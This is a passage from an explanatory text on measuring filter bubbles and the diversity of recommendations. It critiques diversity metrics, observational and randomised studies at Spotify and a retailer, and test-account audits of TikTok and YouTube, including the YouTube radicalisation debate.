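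Measuring diversity over a person's whole history can show narrowing that didn't happen or hide narrowing that did. The coffee buyer in the previous section seemed to lose diversity because the Gini coefficient used all purchases to date. A running count of topics can hide narrowing because it never falls. Someone who watched ten topics in January and only baking since then will still have a count of ten in December. Entropy does fall, but slowly. After six months of half baking and half chess, followed by six months of only baking, the effective number of topics is 1.75 for the whole year but 1 for the latest month. Researchers can avoid these problems by measuring separate periods with the same number of items in each.

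Changes in the catalogue can also affect these measures. If a service adds enough romances to raise their share of its catalogue from 50% to 80%, the effective number of genres in a large random selection falls from 2 to 1.65 without any personalisation. If it instead adds twenty films that it hasn't yet recommended to Nadia or Theo, coverage with the matching mixes drops from 70% to 35% and the Gini coefficient rises from 0.44 to 0.73, although neither of them sees anything different. Comparing each list with what was available on the same date, as Park did when matching clicks to recommendations, helps to separate changes in the system from changes in the supply.

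Changes in who uses the service can have a similar effect. If half of its users watch four topics and the other half watch two, the average is three. If the users who watch four topics leave, the average falls to two even though nobody's habits have changed. Losses can be large even over short periods. In Kasangu and colleagues' study, 34 of 200 participants dropped out during a 48-hour break. Following only the people who stay removes this error but may introduce another, since some users may have left because their feeds had become dull.

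New users can hide narrowing in the same way. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) describes an experiment in which more personalised recommendations led more Spotify users to stream podcasts. People who stream none have an entropy of 0. For example, if 50 of 100 users stream podcasts with an average entropy of 1.0, and personalisation raises the number of listeners to 80 but lowers the average among them to 0.8, the average across all 100 users rises from 0.50 to 0.64. The researchers therefore looked separately at people who would have streamed podcasts either way, and found that their average entropy fell.

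Errors in the topic labels are harder to notice. Platforms and researchers often label items with a model, whose mistakes can add topics that aren't there. If a feed has a hundred baking videos and the model assigns ten of them to ten different wrong topics, the feed appears to have eleven topics. Its effective number is then 1.74, close to that of a genuine 70/30 mix. Using q = 2 reduces the figure to 1.23, because rare topics count for less. Biologists have the same problem with DNA sequencing, where misread sequences can look like new species. Chiu and Chao report that these errors can cause types seen only once to make up more than 60% of a sample. They estimate the true number of such types from those that appear two, three and four times.

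A labelling model can make a varied feed look narrow if it puts every uncertain video in the largest category. If the platform replaces the model halfway through a study, diversity may appear to rise or fall suddenly. Researchers can guard against these errors by labelling the whole period with one version of the model and checking a sample by hand.

### Could the user get out?

A narrow feed is less worrying if the user can easily widen it. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, measure this by asking how likely a user could make a particular recommendation by rating items in the most effective way:

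ρ*(u, i) = the highest probability, over all actions open to user u, that the system recommends item i

They then calculate the share of items for which this best-case probability is higher than chance. If the share is low, the system limits what users can find, whatever they do. A high share doesn't mean users will find those items, because few people would know which ratings to change.

In tests on MovieLens, users of an item-to-item system gained little by rating the films it was about to recommend, because those films were all similar to each other. Changing ratings in their existing history was much more effective. Omar might likewise rate every new baking video he is offered and be no closer to getting recommendations for chess videos.

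Randomness in recommendations raises the chance that a user sees otherwise unreachable items, but the user doesn't control which ones. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) found that more randomness also made each user's recommendations more sensitive to what other people did.

In December 2025, Feng and colleagues proposed a measure called bubble escape potential, which compares two kinds of simulated behaviour. They used a language model to play 200 users based on real viewing records, over eight rounds in which the recommender retrained on the users' choices. In the first run, the researchers told the simulated users to watch some films outside their tastes. In the second, the users relied on the top recommendations and their existing tastes. For each round, the researchers divided the total number of categories recommended in the first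 run by the total in the second, then averaged the results across rounds. A lower figure is supposed to mean a more severe bubble.

On MovieLens, TiCoSeRec, an accurate system, had an escape potential of 1.24, while random recommendations had 1.35. More accurate systems generally scored lower, which Feng and colleagues interpret as a conflict between accuracy and escape. But users can't influence a random recommender, so its score should be 1. A likely explanation is that the explorers were also set to the highest level of activity and the passive users to the lowest. Recommendations came a page at a time, so the explorers may have looked at more pages and therefore seen more categories. If so, every score partly reflects how much users looked at, which makes the difference between 1.24 and 1.35 hard to interpret.

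Another problem is that escape potential is a ratio, so it can fall even when everyone sees more categories. A system that shows passive users two categories and explorers three scores 1.5, while one that shows them ten and eleven scores 1.1, which counts as a worse bubble. This may also explain the paper's most surprising result, that replacing up to 30% of the recommendations with random ones slightly lowered the escape potential. If random items added two categories to each group's list in the first example, the counts would rise to four and five, and the ratio would fall to 1.25. Giving both groups the same number of recommendations, and publishing the two counts alongside the ratio, would show whether exploring had really widened what users saw.

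## How to tell the recommender's effect from the user's own choices

Suppose a film service finds that Nadia watched fewer genres this year than last year. The recommender may have caused this, or she may have discovered that she likes romances. To separate the two, the service would need to know what she would have watched this year without the recommender. Nobody can observe that, so researchers use a substitute, such as the viewing of people who ignored their recommendations. A poor substitute can make a recommender that narrows people's viewing appear to widen it.

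### Why followers and non-followers are hard to compare

Imagine a video app with 100 users. Fifty are curious people who watch six topics and would still watch six in a year's time without a recommender. The other fifty watch five topics now and would watch only three in a year's time, even without a recommender. Suppose that anyone who follows recommendations ends the year watching one fewer topic than they otherwise would. Curious people are more willing to try suggestions, so 40 of them follow the recommendations, but only 10 of the others do.

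| Group | Topics at the start | Topics after a year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed recommendations (40 curious, 10 settling) | 5.8 | 4.4 | −1.4 |
| Ignored recommendations (10 curious, 40 settling) | 5.2 | 3.6 | −1.6 |
| Offered recommendations after a coin toss | 5.5 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| Not offered recommendations after a coin toss | 5.5 | 4.5 | −1.0 |

A researcher with only the usage records would see the first two rows. The followers narrowed less, so the recommendations would seem to have protected them, even though every follower lost a topic because of the recommendations. This is selection bias, because the two groups contain different kinds of people, who would have ended the year differently anyway. Measuring each group's change instead of its final range doesn't remove the bias here, because the settling users would have lost two topics whatever the app did.

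In the last two rows, the app tosses a coin for each user to decide whether they get recommendations. The two groups therefore have about the same mix of people, and the group with recommendations loses half a topic more than the other. Half of the people in that group follow the recommendations, so the loss per follower is 0.5/0.5, or one topic, which is the right answer. This division assumes that recommendations have no effect on people who ignore them.

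Records from the film site MovieLens show the same pattern as the first two rows. In *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014), Nguyen, Hui and colleagues found that the site recommended a slightly narrower set of films to people over time. The films people rated also became more alike, but less so for people who took the site's recommendations, and those people also gave higher ratings.

According to GroupLens, the research group that runs MovieLens, the study's researchers left out each person's first 15 ratings because the site had picked those films to learn the person's tastes. They also left out the next three months, when new members often rate films they saw before joining. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and compared the films using descriptive tags, as Noordeh and colleagues later did in their simulation. Followers were people who had taken recommendations in at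 least half of their blocks, and the comparison group had taken none. The researchers chose these cut-offs after looking at how the percentage of blocks in which people took recommendations was distributed.

GroupLens concludes that people naturally narrow what they watch as they develop preferences, and that recommenders can help them keep a wider range. The first claim is fairly well supported, since people who took no recommendations also narrowed. The model by Aridor and colleagues, in which cautious viewers stay close to films they know, suggests one possible reason. The second claim has much weaker support. Recommendations may have introduced the people who followed them to new kinds of film, or people with lasting curiosity may have been more willing to take recommendations. The higher ratings these people gave fit either explanation.

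A person can also watch a recommended film for another reason, such as all their friends talking about it. The study would then count them as a follower partly because they have popular tastes.

### Comparing one person's choices with the system's

Researchers can split each person's consumption into what the user chose and what the recommender chose, which avoids comparing different people. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) did this in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, using four weeks of records from July 2019 that covered more than 100 million users. They called listening organic if the user searched for the music, played it from their own collection or chose a playlist made by another user. They called it programmed if Spotify picked the songs, as in a personalised playlist or a radio station based on one song.

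To measure range, they gave each song a vector of 40 numbers, trained so that songs that often share a playlist have similar vectors. They averaged the vectors of everything a person had played, then computed the average cosine similarity between each song's vector and this mean vector. A person who plays only one song scores 1, and lower scores mean a wider range.

The vast majority of users had a narrower range in their programmed listening than in their organic listening. This is good evidence about what Spotify's playlists and stations contained, but weaker evidence that they narrowed anybody's listening overall, because people may use programmed and organic listening for different purposes. Somebody might put on a jazz station for dinner every evening and look for new music at the weekend. If Spotify removed the station, they might play one jazz album every evening instead.

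The score also depends on the number of songs. If a person plays n songs equally often and the songs have nothing in common (the cosine between any two is 0), the score is 1/√n. Four unrelated songs score 0.5 and twenty-five score 0.2, although both sets are as varied as possible. A person's programmed range could therefore seem narrower just because they play far fewer programmed songs than organic ones. Anderson and colleagues grouped people by total listening in several analyses, but this doesn't equalise the amounts of programmed and organic listening within one person.

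Anderson and colleagues also compared users whose range had widened between July 2018 and July 2019 with users whose range had narrowed. Those whose range had widened did more of their listening from their own collections and less from radio stations and Spotify's playlists. Depending less on recommendations may have widened their range. But the new interests may also have come first, since somebody who has just discovered Brazilian music may start building a collection of it. Anderson and colleagues don't claim to know which caused which.

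Most people's position changed little over the year, with a correlation of 0.56 between their scores at the start and end. There could still have been a general narrowing. For this comparison, the researchers converted the scores into ranks among people who listened a similar amount, and those ranks would stay the same if everybody narrowed together.

The year's records also leave out people who stopped using Spotify. Among the least active subscribers, those with the narrowest listening left at a rate 30 percentage points above the overall average, compared with 5 points above it for those with the widest. The group that remained after a year therefore had a larger share of wide-ranging listeners than the group at the start.

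The paper includes a week-long randomised experiment with 540,000 users of the free service, in which Spotify changed how it chose songs for playlists of songs from particular decades. Choosing songs by their similarity to a person's past listening, instead of by popularity, led people with narrow tastes to stream 25.66% more songs and people with wide tastes to stream 10.03% more. The experiment measured streams and skips, not the variety of what people heard, so it doesn't show whether the recommendations caused the narrower listening in the records.

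Spotify's "programmed" listening also mixes algorithmic and human selection, because it includes playlists made by editors. *Follow the guides* (2021) separates the two on music platforms and reports that they may push the diversity of a person's listening in opposite directions, depending on the type of user. It also reports that French radio stations generally repeated songs more than the platforms' users did, but often played more songs by less popular artists. Somebody who replaced the radio with a streaming service could therefore hear less repetition but more songs by popular artists.

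### Following users for a year without a comparison group

Many studies simply follow users over time. Sukiennik, Gao and Li (2024), in *Uncovering the Deep Filter Bubble*, tracked 400,000 people who had joined a large Chinese short-video platform on the same day. For each week of the following year, they counted how many categories of video each person watched, leaving out videos skipped immediately. The platform sorted its videos into 58 broad categories, 326 narrower ones and 512 narrower still, so a video might come under sport, then football, then a particular team.

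The number of broad categories that people watched fell unevenly over the year. The number of mid-level categories rose, partly offsetting this fall, and the number of the most detailed categories stayed roughly constant. Sukiennik and colleagues give the example of a new user who watches videos about games, films and music. By the end of the year, the system has learned that this person prefers games and shows them four or five kinds of game. The paper's closing discussion reverses the directions for the broad and middle levels, but its week-by-week results show the broad level narrowing.

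We can't tell from this study how much the recommender contributed to the decline in broad categories, because nobody in the study used the platform without one. We would expect such a decline from a narrowing recommender, but also from new users finding out what they like.

We would also expect the number of categories to fall if people were losing interest in the app. The dataset has 400 million views, or 1,000 per person, which is about 19 a week. With so few videos, the number of categories depends heavily on how much someone watches. A person who liked 20 categories equally would see an average of 12.8 of them in 20 random videos and 10.7 in 15. If people watched a quarter fewer videos by the end of the year, they could lose two categories without any change in their tastes or in the recommendations.

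Sukiennik and colleagues also report the share of people "in" a filter bubble, which they define as having watched fewer categories that week than the median user. This measure can't detect a general narrowing, because if everybody's count halved, the median would halve too and the same people would be below it. It is also a poor measure of filter bubbles in the strict sense, because some people will be below the median on any platform, including one that recommends videos at random.

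The study then separates videos that people had liked, shared or commented on, or whose creators they had followed, from videos that they had only watched for more than half their length. For the videos they had only watched, the share of people below the median fell steadily over most of the year. For the other videos, it fell for three months, then rose above its starting level and stayed there. Sukiennik and colleagues suggest that the recommender may put too much weight on likes and similar signals. This is plausible, but users decide which videos to like. Someone may watch videos on ten topics and like only those about football and dogs, whatever weight the recommender gives to likes.

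### Comparing what people are offered with what they click

Records are more useful when they include both what the system recommended and what people chose. In the news app that Park studied, the largest category made up 37% of all recommended articles, while the largest category among clicks made up 69%. Taken together, readers' clicks were therefore much more concentrated than the recommendations.

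For individual readers, the average gap in entropy (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.288 before Park corrected for the small number of clicks. After the correction, it was 0.032 among people with at least five clicks and 0.010 among those with at least ten. The gap in concentration remained.

The readers' own preferences may not explain all of this remaining gap, because 65% of the clicks came through the app's headline areas and only 9% through the home feed. If the headlines on most days are about politics, people who read them will mostly click on politics, even if they would have been just as happy with science. The app's editors and layout can therefore narrow what people read, and a study that attributes all narrowing to either "the algorithm" or "the user" will count that influence as the user's choice.

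The app might be able to find out what people would have chosen by asking them. Park compared people's clicks with the interests they had selected in the app. For 77% of the 698 people with enough data, the category they clicked most was among their selected interests, compared with 55% to 62% when people were matched with interests at random, depending on the method. When Park compared all of each person's selected interests with the three categories they clicked most, the average overlap was only 0.23 on the Jaccard index.

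People's stated interests are thus a poor guide to what they would read without a recommender. People could also change their settings at any time, and the app kept only the latest version of the more detailed preferences, so some recorded interests may reflect what the app had already led people to read.

### Offering recommendations at random

Random assignment deals with selection bias because people's curiosity, free time and tastes don't affect which group they end up in. The best-documented example on range of topics is the Spotify podcast experiment reported in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues. It ran for two weeks in April and May 2019 with 852,937 subscribers in seventeen countries, none of whom had played or followed a podcast on the service before.

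Everyone in the experiment saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the Spotify app's home page. For one group, a model chose the podcasts based on each person's music listening and demographic details. The other group saw the ten podcasts that were most popular among people of the same gender, age group and country. The experiment therefore compared personalised recommendations with popular ones, and had no group without recommendations.

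Spotify had already sorted all its users into 10,000 blocks, and it randomly assigned whole blocks rather than individual people. It assigned 86 blocks to the personalised list and 94 to the popular one. People in the same block had also been through the same earlier experiments. The researchers therefore calculated their margins of error from the differences between blocks, so the results are less certain than one would expect from the number of people.

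Personalisation increased the number of people who played any podcast by 36.33%, and the number of plays per person by 28.90%. Among those who played at least one, the average entropy of podcast categories was 11.51% lower in the personalised group. This comparison reintroduces selection bias, because the personalised list attracted extra listeners and so the two sets of listeners no longer contain the same kinds of people. Counting everyone avoids this bias, but non-listeners score 0, so the extra listeners raised the personalised group's average, which was 21.16% higher.

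Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast with either list. In the control group, these are the people who played one, assuming that personalisation never put anybody off. In the personalised group, they are mixed in with people who listened only because of the personalised list, so the researchers used age, gender and the age of the account to estimate each listener's chance of being one or the other. Among people who would have listened either way, entropy was 11.29% lower with the personalised list. This estimate is only as good as those three facts are at separating the two kinds of listener. None of them directly measures curiosity, which was the source of the researcher's mistake in the video app example.

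In absolute terms, the fall was 0.070, from about 0.62 to 0.55. By Jost's method from the previous section, the effective number of categories fell from about 1.86 to 1.73. That is a small change for a person, though perhaps a large one for a list of ten suggestions to produce in two weeks.

Some of the fall may come from how podcasts were tagged rather than from people playing a narrower range. Spotify allowed a podcast to have several category tags and divided each play equally among them. A person who played only *World's Best Parents*, which has four tags, would have an effective number of 4, the same as someone who played four podcasts on four different subjects. A person who played ten true-crime podcasts with one tag each would have an effective number of 1. Most users played nothing during the two weeks, and those who played a podcast only because of the personalised list averaged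 about 1.5 plays. With so few plays per person, the number of tags on each podcast affects the result a good deal. The researchers say they can't tell how much of the fall came from the personalised podcasts having fewer tags.

Individual diversity fell, but collective diversity rose. The Gini coefficient across the 1,000 most-played podcasts fell from 0.692 to 0.642, so the audience was less concentrated on the hits. There was also less homogenisation, as listeners' mixes of categories differed 5.96% more from the average mix on the researchers' measure.

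The effects reached parts of the app that the experiment hadn't changed. Among people who found podcasts outside the home page, for example by searching, the entropy of those plays was 3.31% lower in the personalised group, compared with 17.70% lower for plays from the home page. Both figures compare only people who played something, so they have the selection problem described above. Some of the plays outside the home page may have been further episodes of a podcast first found on it.

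The differences shrank quickly after the experiment ended. This suggests that the personalised row hadn't changed people's habits much, but it had little opportunity to, because it disappeared as soon as somebody played or followed a podcast. In late May, Spotify gave the personalised row to everyone, so the records from June and July can't be used to compare people with and without it.

### Recommendations compared with none

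In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, Lee and Hosanagar (2017) analysed a two-week experiment from August 2013 on the Canadian site of a large North American retailer, with 1,138,238 visitors. The retailer set aside about a tenth of visitors for each of two groups, which saw a panel of recommendations on product pages. One group saw what people who viewed the product had also viewed, and the other saw what people who bought it had also bought. The remaining visitors saw no panel.

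Both kinds of panel made sales more concentrated across the shop's product subcategories, such as speakers or desktop computers. The panel based on purchases had the stronger effect. Without recommendations, the five best-selling subcategories took 10.0% of sales, and with that panel the top five took 14.5%. Sales of less popular products also rose, but not as much as sales of popular ones.

The researchers found no clear change in the range of products that individual shoppers bought. The range was slightly wider in some departments and slightly narrower in others, and most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. This is weak evidence that the panels had no effect, because only about 1.5% of visitors bought anything, and most of those bought a single item, which is too little to show whether a person's range is wide or narrow.

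The measure also made small changes hard to see. Lee and Hosanagar calculated a Gini coefficient for each person across all 963 of the shop's subcategories. A person who buys from one subcategory has a coefficient of 0.9990, which falls only to 0.9979 if they buy equally from two.

Lee and Hosanagar found another sign that people were exploring. For each of the five best-selling subcategories, they counted the other subcategories that at least one of its customers also bought from. The average was 36.2 without recommendations and 51.8 with the panel based on purchases. They conclude that individual shoppers bought from more subcategories, but that similar shoppers explored in the same direction, which made total sales more concentrated. This explanation is plausible, but a few heavy buyers could produce much of the increase, because one customer who buys from ten subcategories links each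 of them to nine others. Customers who saw this panel also bought 5% more items each, and buying more items creates more links even if shoppers are no more inclined to explore.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The two experiments seem to contradict each other, since recommendations spread attention out at Spotify and concentrated it at the retailer.

| | Podcasts at Spotify | Canadian retailer |
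|---|---|---|
| People | 852,937 | 1,138,238 |
| Duration | Two weeks, 2019 | Two weeks, 2013 |
| Comparison group | Saw the most popular podcasts for their age, gender and country | Saw no recommendations |
| Individual diversity | Entropy about 11% lower | No clear change |
| Collective diversity | Higher | Lower |

Holtz and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how the studies measured diversity. Their own study looked at categories of content, while earlier research mostly looked at how sales were distributed. But they also calculated the Gini coefficient for podcasts, the same kind of measure the retail study used, and it too showed attention spreading out. So the measure can't be the main reason the studies disagree about collective diversity.

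The difference in comparison groups is a better explanation. At Spotify, people in the control group who shared a country, gender and age group all saw the same ten hits, so almost any personalised list would have spread their attention more widely. The retailer's control group had no list and found products by searching and browsing. Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation produced both results a decade before the Spotify experiment. Its recommenders concentrated sales compared with no recommender but spread them out compared with a list of best sellers.

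The effect on individual diversity can depend on the comparison in the same way. Suppose someone would listen to one category of podcast without any suggestions, three with a list of popular podcasts and two with a personalised list. Personalisation then doubles their range compared with no suggestions and cuts it by a third compared with the popular list. A service deciding whether to personalise an existing list of hits needs the second comparison. Someone asking whether recommenders have narrowed what people listen to probably means the first.

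The type of product may matter too. Recommendations based on purchases often suggest things that go with an item, such as a case for a new phone, and these may belong to a different subcategory. Spotify's model used people's taste in music to predict which podcasts they would follow, so its recommendations lacked this source of variety.

Holtz and colleagues describe a field experiment by Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2019) in which personalisation on a news site reduced the diversity of what individuals read. As with the podcasts, the reduction extended to sections that weren't personalised. Personalisation therefore narrowed individual consumption in both the podcast and news experiments. The retail experiment, in which most buyers bought only one thing, did not find this effect.

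This evidence shows little about what happens over years. Spotify worked out its podcast recommendations before the experiment and never updated them, so what people played couldn't influence what they saw next. The retailer updated its recommendations every three days, but it used data from the entire site, and 77% of the visitors in the experiment saw no recommendations. The system therefore learned mostly from behaviour it hadn't influenced. The feedback loop might have been stronger if everybody had seen recommendations.

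Both experiments also measured what people consumed but did not report how varied the recommendations were. People could have played a narrower range of podcasts because the personalised lists covered fewer subjects, or because the lists were just as varied but made one podcast so appealing that people looked no further. Spotify would need to recommend a wider range to fix the first problem, but doing so might not affect the second.

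Nadia's film service could avoid most of these problems with a longer experiment. It could randomly assign people to personalised recommendations, popular films or no recommendations for a year, and record what it showed them and what they watched. To let a feedback loop develop as it would in normal use, it would have to train the personalised system only on the behaviour of the people who receive its recommendations. This would be expensive, because many customers would get a worse product for a year and some would leave. The service would also have to track how many people left each group, because those who stayed would no longer be a random selection.

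## How to audit a platform from outside with test accounts

Only a platform can run an experiment like Spotify's, because only it decides who gets which recommendations. Outsiders can instead open their own accounts, control what those accounts do and record what the platform shows them. Researchers call this an audit and the accounts sock puppets. An audit can measure exposure but not consumption, because the researcher decides what each account watches. Michiels and colleagues (2023) also studied exposure, on the two news sites in Albert and colleagues' example of an exposure bubble.

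### Setting up the accounts

*The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Mosnar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. Researchers choose a question, write a scenario for each account, have bots or people act it out, then record and analyse the platform's responses. Much of the skill is in making sure the accounts differ only in the ways the researchers intended.

If a test account carries traces of an earlier test, its feed may already favour a topic on the first day, which makes the later drift look smaller than it is. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, took particular care to avoid this in an audit of TikTok's main feed. They opened new accounts with random email addresses, skipped TikTok's question about interests and denied it access to contacts. They also reset the advertising identifier and the app's stored data on each simulated phone. *Empire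 Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube, used each account only once. Auditors can often detect leftover traces by recording the feed before the script starts.

Test accounts and controls also need to match in location, language and device. If they were in different countries, differences in what is popular locally could look like personalisation. *Empire Amplifier* used computers in Kyrgyzstan and set the browser's language to Kyrgyz. Most earlier audits of TikTok used its website, although about two-thirds of its traffic comes from mobile devices and nobody outside the company knows whether the website and the app give the same recommendations. Kaplan and colleagues therefore ran the Android app.

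The auditor then gives each account an interest. Kaplan and colleagues searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting and watched the first 25 results. They went on to 200 videos in the main feed, watching every video on the chosen topic to the end and leaving the others within two seconds. An audit may find no personalisation where real users get plenty if its script sends weaker signals than they do, and it may exaggerate personalisation if the signals are stronger.

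### Controls and copies

A control account runs at the same time but shows no interest in the topic. The table gives each topic's share of the 200 videos in the TikTok audit.

| Topic | Interested account | Control account |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% |

Cooking was about five times as common in the cooking feed as in the control feed, and betting was about thirty times as common in the betting feed. Without the controls, TikTok would seem to have personalised the two feeds equally. The controls have to run at the same time as the test accounts because an event such as an election can change everybody's feed.

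A control account that skips every video isn't quite neutral, because the platform may treat skipping a cooking video as a lack of interest in cooking. In some of their tests, Kaplan and colleagues avoided this problem by requesting the next 200 videos from TikTok's servers without reporting whether the account had watched any of them.

They also copied an account by replaying its viewing record to TikTok from new accounts. Four copies received about as many cooking videos as the original. Researchers can then change one thing about a copy and measure the effect. In a test with cooking, the topic made up 30.5% of the videos shown to copies that kept watching it, 16% for copies that skipped it, and 4.75% for copies that marked each cooking video "Not Interested". In ten of fifteen further runs across the three topics, "Not Interested" reduced videos on the topic significantly more than skipping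 did.

Some copies went back to watching the topic after 200 videos of skipping it. In eleven of the fifteen runs, they soon saw significantly more of it than copies that kept skipping. This happened in all five cooking runs but only two of the five betting runs. Betting videos are rare, so the returning accounts may have had few chances to watch one.

The betting runs also show why an audit needs repetition. With a single run, the researchers could have reported either result. Recording more videos from the same account doesn't solve this, because each video it watches influences what it is shown next. Four hundred videos from two accounts are therefore much weaker evidence than one video from each of four hundred accounts.

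### What to record and how to label it

*Empire Amplifier* recorded four kinds of YouTube recommendation: the homepage, search results, the sidebar and the videos that play automatically. An audit's results depend on which of these it records and how many items it counts. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained some accounts on strongly left-wing videos. The first recommendation on the homepage was also strongly left-wing 58% of the time, compared with 33.6% across the first eight.

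Recording a feed can change it. Kaplan and colleagues took the link to each TikTok video from the app's network traffic rather than pressing "Share", which TikTok might have treated as a sign of interest.

An audit may collect tens of thousands of videos, so researchers now often use language models to label them. Kaplan and colleagues checked ChatGPT's labels against those of four people and found that it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos. The script running the test account used the same labels to choose which videos to watch, so the account would also have skipped those videos. Labelling errors in an audit like this affect both the count of videos on a topic and the account's behaviour.

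Most audits track the share of one topic, which measures only part of narrowing. If 44.5% of a feed is about cooking, the rest could cover two other topics or fifty. To measure the range of topics, researchers have to label the whole feed.

How long an audit runs can also change its conclusion. In *Normalizing toxicity*, the share of misogynistic videos in the feeds of four scripted TikTok accounts rose from 13% to 56% in five days. After that, the share kept rising for two accounts, but for the other two, milder material began to replace the openly misogynistic videos.

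### Accounts that never get bored

A scripted test account can narrow a feed that would stay the same for a person. Suppose an app sets cooking's share of tomorrow's feed to its share of the videos a user finished today, and today's feed has 40 cooking videos and 60 others. A script that finishes all 40 cooking videos and skips the rest gets only cooking tomorrow. A person might finish 10 cooking videos, get bored with cooking and finish 15 of the others. Cooking is then 10 of the 25 finished videos, or 40%, so its share of the feed doesn't change.

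One remedy is to train the test accounts on real people's behavior. For *PersonaAct*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded two people watching 1,719 short videos in 27 sessions. An automated interviewer asked each person about their habits and wrote a profile, or persona. The researchers then trained a model to predict how long that person would watch a video, based on the persona and the video's images and sound. Both people behaved very differently from the usual scripted account, with median viewing times of 5.0 and 7.3 seconds and likes on only 6% to 7% of the videos.

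The model imitated them only roughly. Its predictions for the first person were off by 5.1 seconds on average, compared with 6.7 for a general-purpose model. For the second person, both models were off by 19.1 seconds on average, although the trained model's error was smaller relative to the length of each viewing. Removing the persona raised the relative error for the first person only from 0.617 to 0.633, so nearly all the improvement came from training on viewing records.

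Zhao and colleagues ran two simulated viewers on new accounts at Bilibili, a Chinese video site, and counted the categories in each block of 50 videos. After 800 videos, the count had fallen by 20% for the first viewer and 40% for the second. Because every block was the same size, differences in sample size can't explain the fall. But the researchers report no control account, and a platform may show any new user an unusually wide mix at first, so part of the fall could be due to the end of that initial period.

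They then tested how easily the feed changed on three platforms. Each simulated viewer watched 400 videos normally and another 400 with its habits reversed, spending little time on what it would usually watch longest. The table shows how much the mix of categories differed between the two halves, where 0 means no difference and 1 means no categories in common.

| Platform | First viewer | Second viewer |
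|---|---|---|
| Bilibili | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Douyin | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Kuaishou | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Zhao and colleagues call this figure bubble escape potential and interpret a low value as a feed that is hard to escape. Feng and colleagues used the same name for a different measure. On Bilibili, comedy fell from 17.5% of the first viewer's feed to 6.25%, but the mix might have changed over 400 videos even if the viewer's habits had stayed the same. A copy of the account that kept to the original viewing habits would show how much of the change came from the reversal. The simulations were also based on only two people, so the figures are a poor guide to how the platforms compare for everyone else.

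### The YouTube "rabbit hole" dispute

Researchers developed many of these methods while debating whether YouTube led people towards extreme politics. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019. They studied "alt-right" channels, which promote white nationalism, and "alt-lite" channels, which flirt with similar ideas but reject the label. They simulated a user who started at an alt-lite channel and followed five of YouTube's channel recommendations at random. This user came across an alt-right channel about 4% of the time, compared with about 0.05% when following video recommendations.

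The researchers also found that many people who at first commented only on milder channels later commented on alt-right ones. The comments don't show what caused this shift. The recommendations they studied were not personalised, and they declined to make strong claims about YouTube's role.

Haroon and colleagues added the missing personalisation by training 100,000 automated browsers on 100 political videos each. They then had each browser follow the "up next" recommendation up to 20 times. Their preprint, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), described the recommendations as "increasingly radical", but in the published version they reported no meaningful increase in extremity. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average position of the matching videos moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for strongly left-wing accounts and from +0.77 to +0.79 for strongly right-wing ones.

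The published audit found that channels that existing lists class as extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic supplied 1.2% of the first recommendations and 2.5% of the tenth. About 36% of the accounts encountered at least one such channel. But these accounts accepted every recommendation, as the researchers acknowledge, so the figures describe what YouTube offered to a viewer who followed its recommendations unusually closely.

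Data from volunteers can show which recommendations people follow. For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2022), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues had 1,181 Americans install a browser extension in the second half of 2020. It recorded the videos they watched and the recommendations YouTube showed beside them. During the study, 7.3% of participants followed a recommendation to an "alternative" or extremist channel. The researchers counted this as a rabbit hole only if the new channel was of a more extreme type than the last and the person subscribed to no channels of that type. Only 3.0% of participants and 0.01% of video visits met that definition.

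People who subscribed to at least one alternative channel accounted for 92.9% of views of such channels. Chen and colleagues' definition is strict, though, because it no longer applies once somebody subscribes. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* notes that recommendations could still have introduced people to the channels. YouTube had also changed its recommendations in 2019, so the data can't show what happened before then.

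Volunteers' records still don't show what the same person would have watched under different conditions. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to supply this comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took 125 real viewing histories, most of them from people who watched a lot of far-right videos, and had four accounts watch the first 60 videos of each. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed only recommendations. Of those three, one chose the first video in the sidebar, one chose a random video from the sidebar and one chose a random video from the homepage.

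On average, the accounts that relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos than the person had. The difference was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right material. In a second experiment, accounts watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to a moderate person's history. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 more videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

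This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube in 2023 pushed committed partisans toward more extreme videos. It is weaker evidence about what they would have watched without a recommender, because some of the videos in their real histories probably came from recommendations. The bots also went through months of viewing in two or three days. Hosseinmardi and colleagues didn't measure whether the feeds covered fewer topics, which can happen even as a feed becomes less partisan.

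### Polarising topics on TikTok

Later audits have compared several topics and let the accounts react to their feeds for days. The results depend heavily on the topic. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts on the TikTok website through servers in the United States. They studied the flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change and US politics, with some accounts on each side, and used cooking as a neutral comparison.

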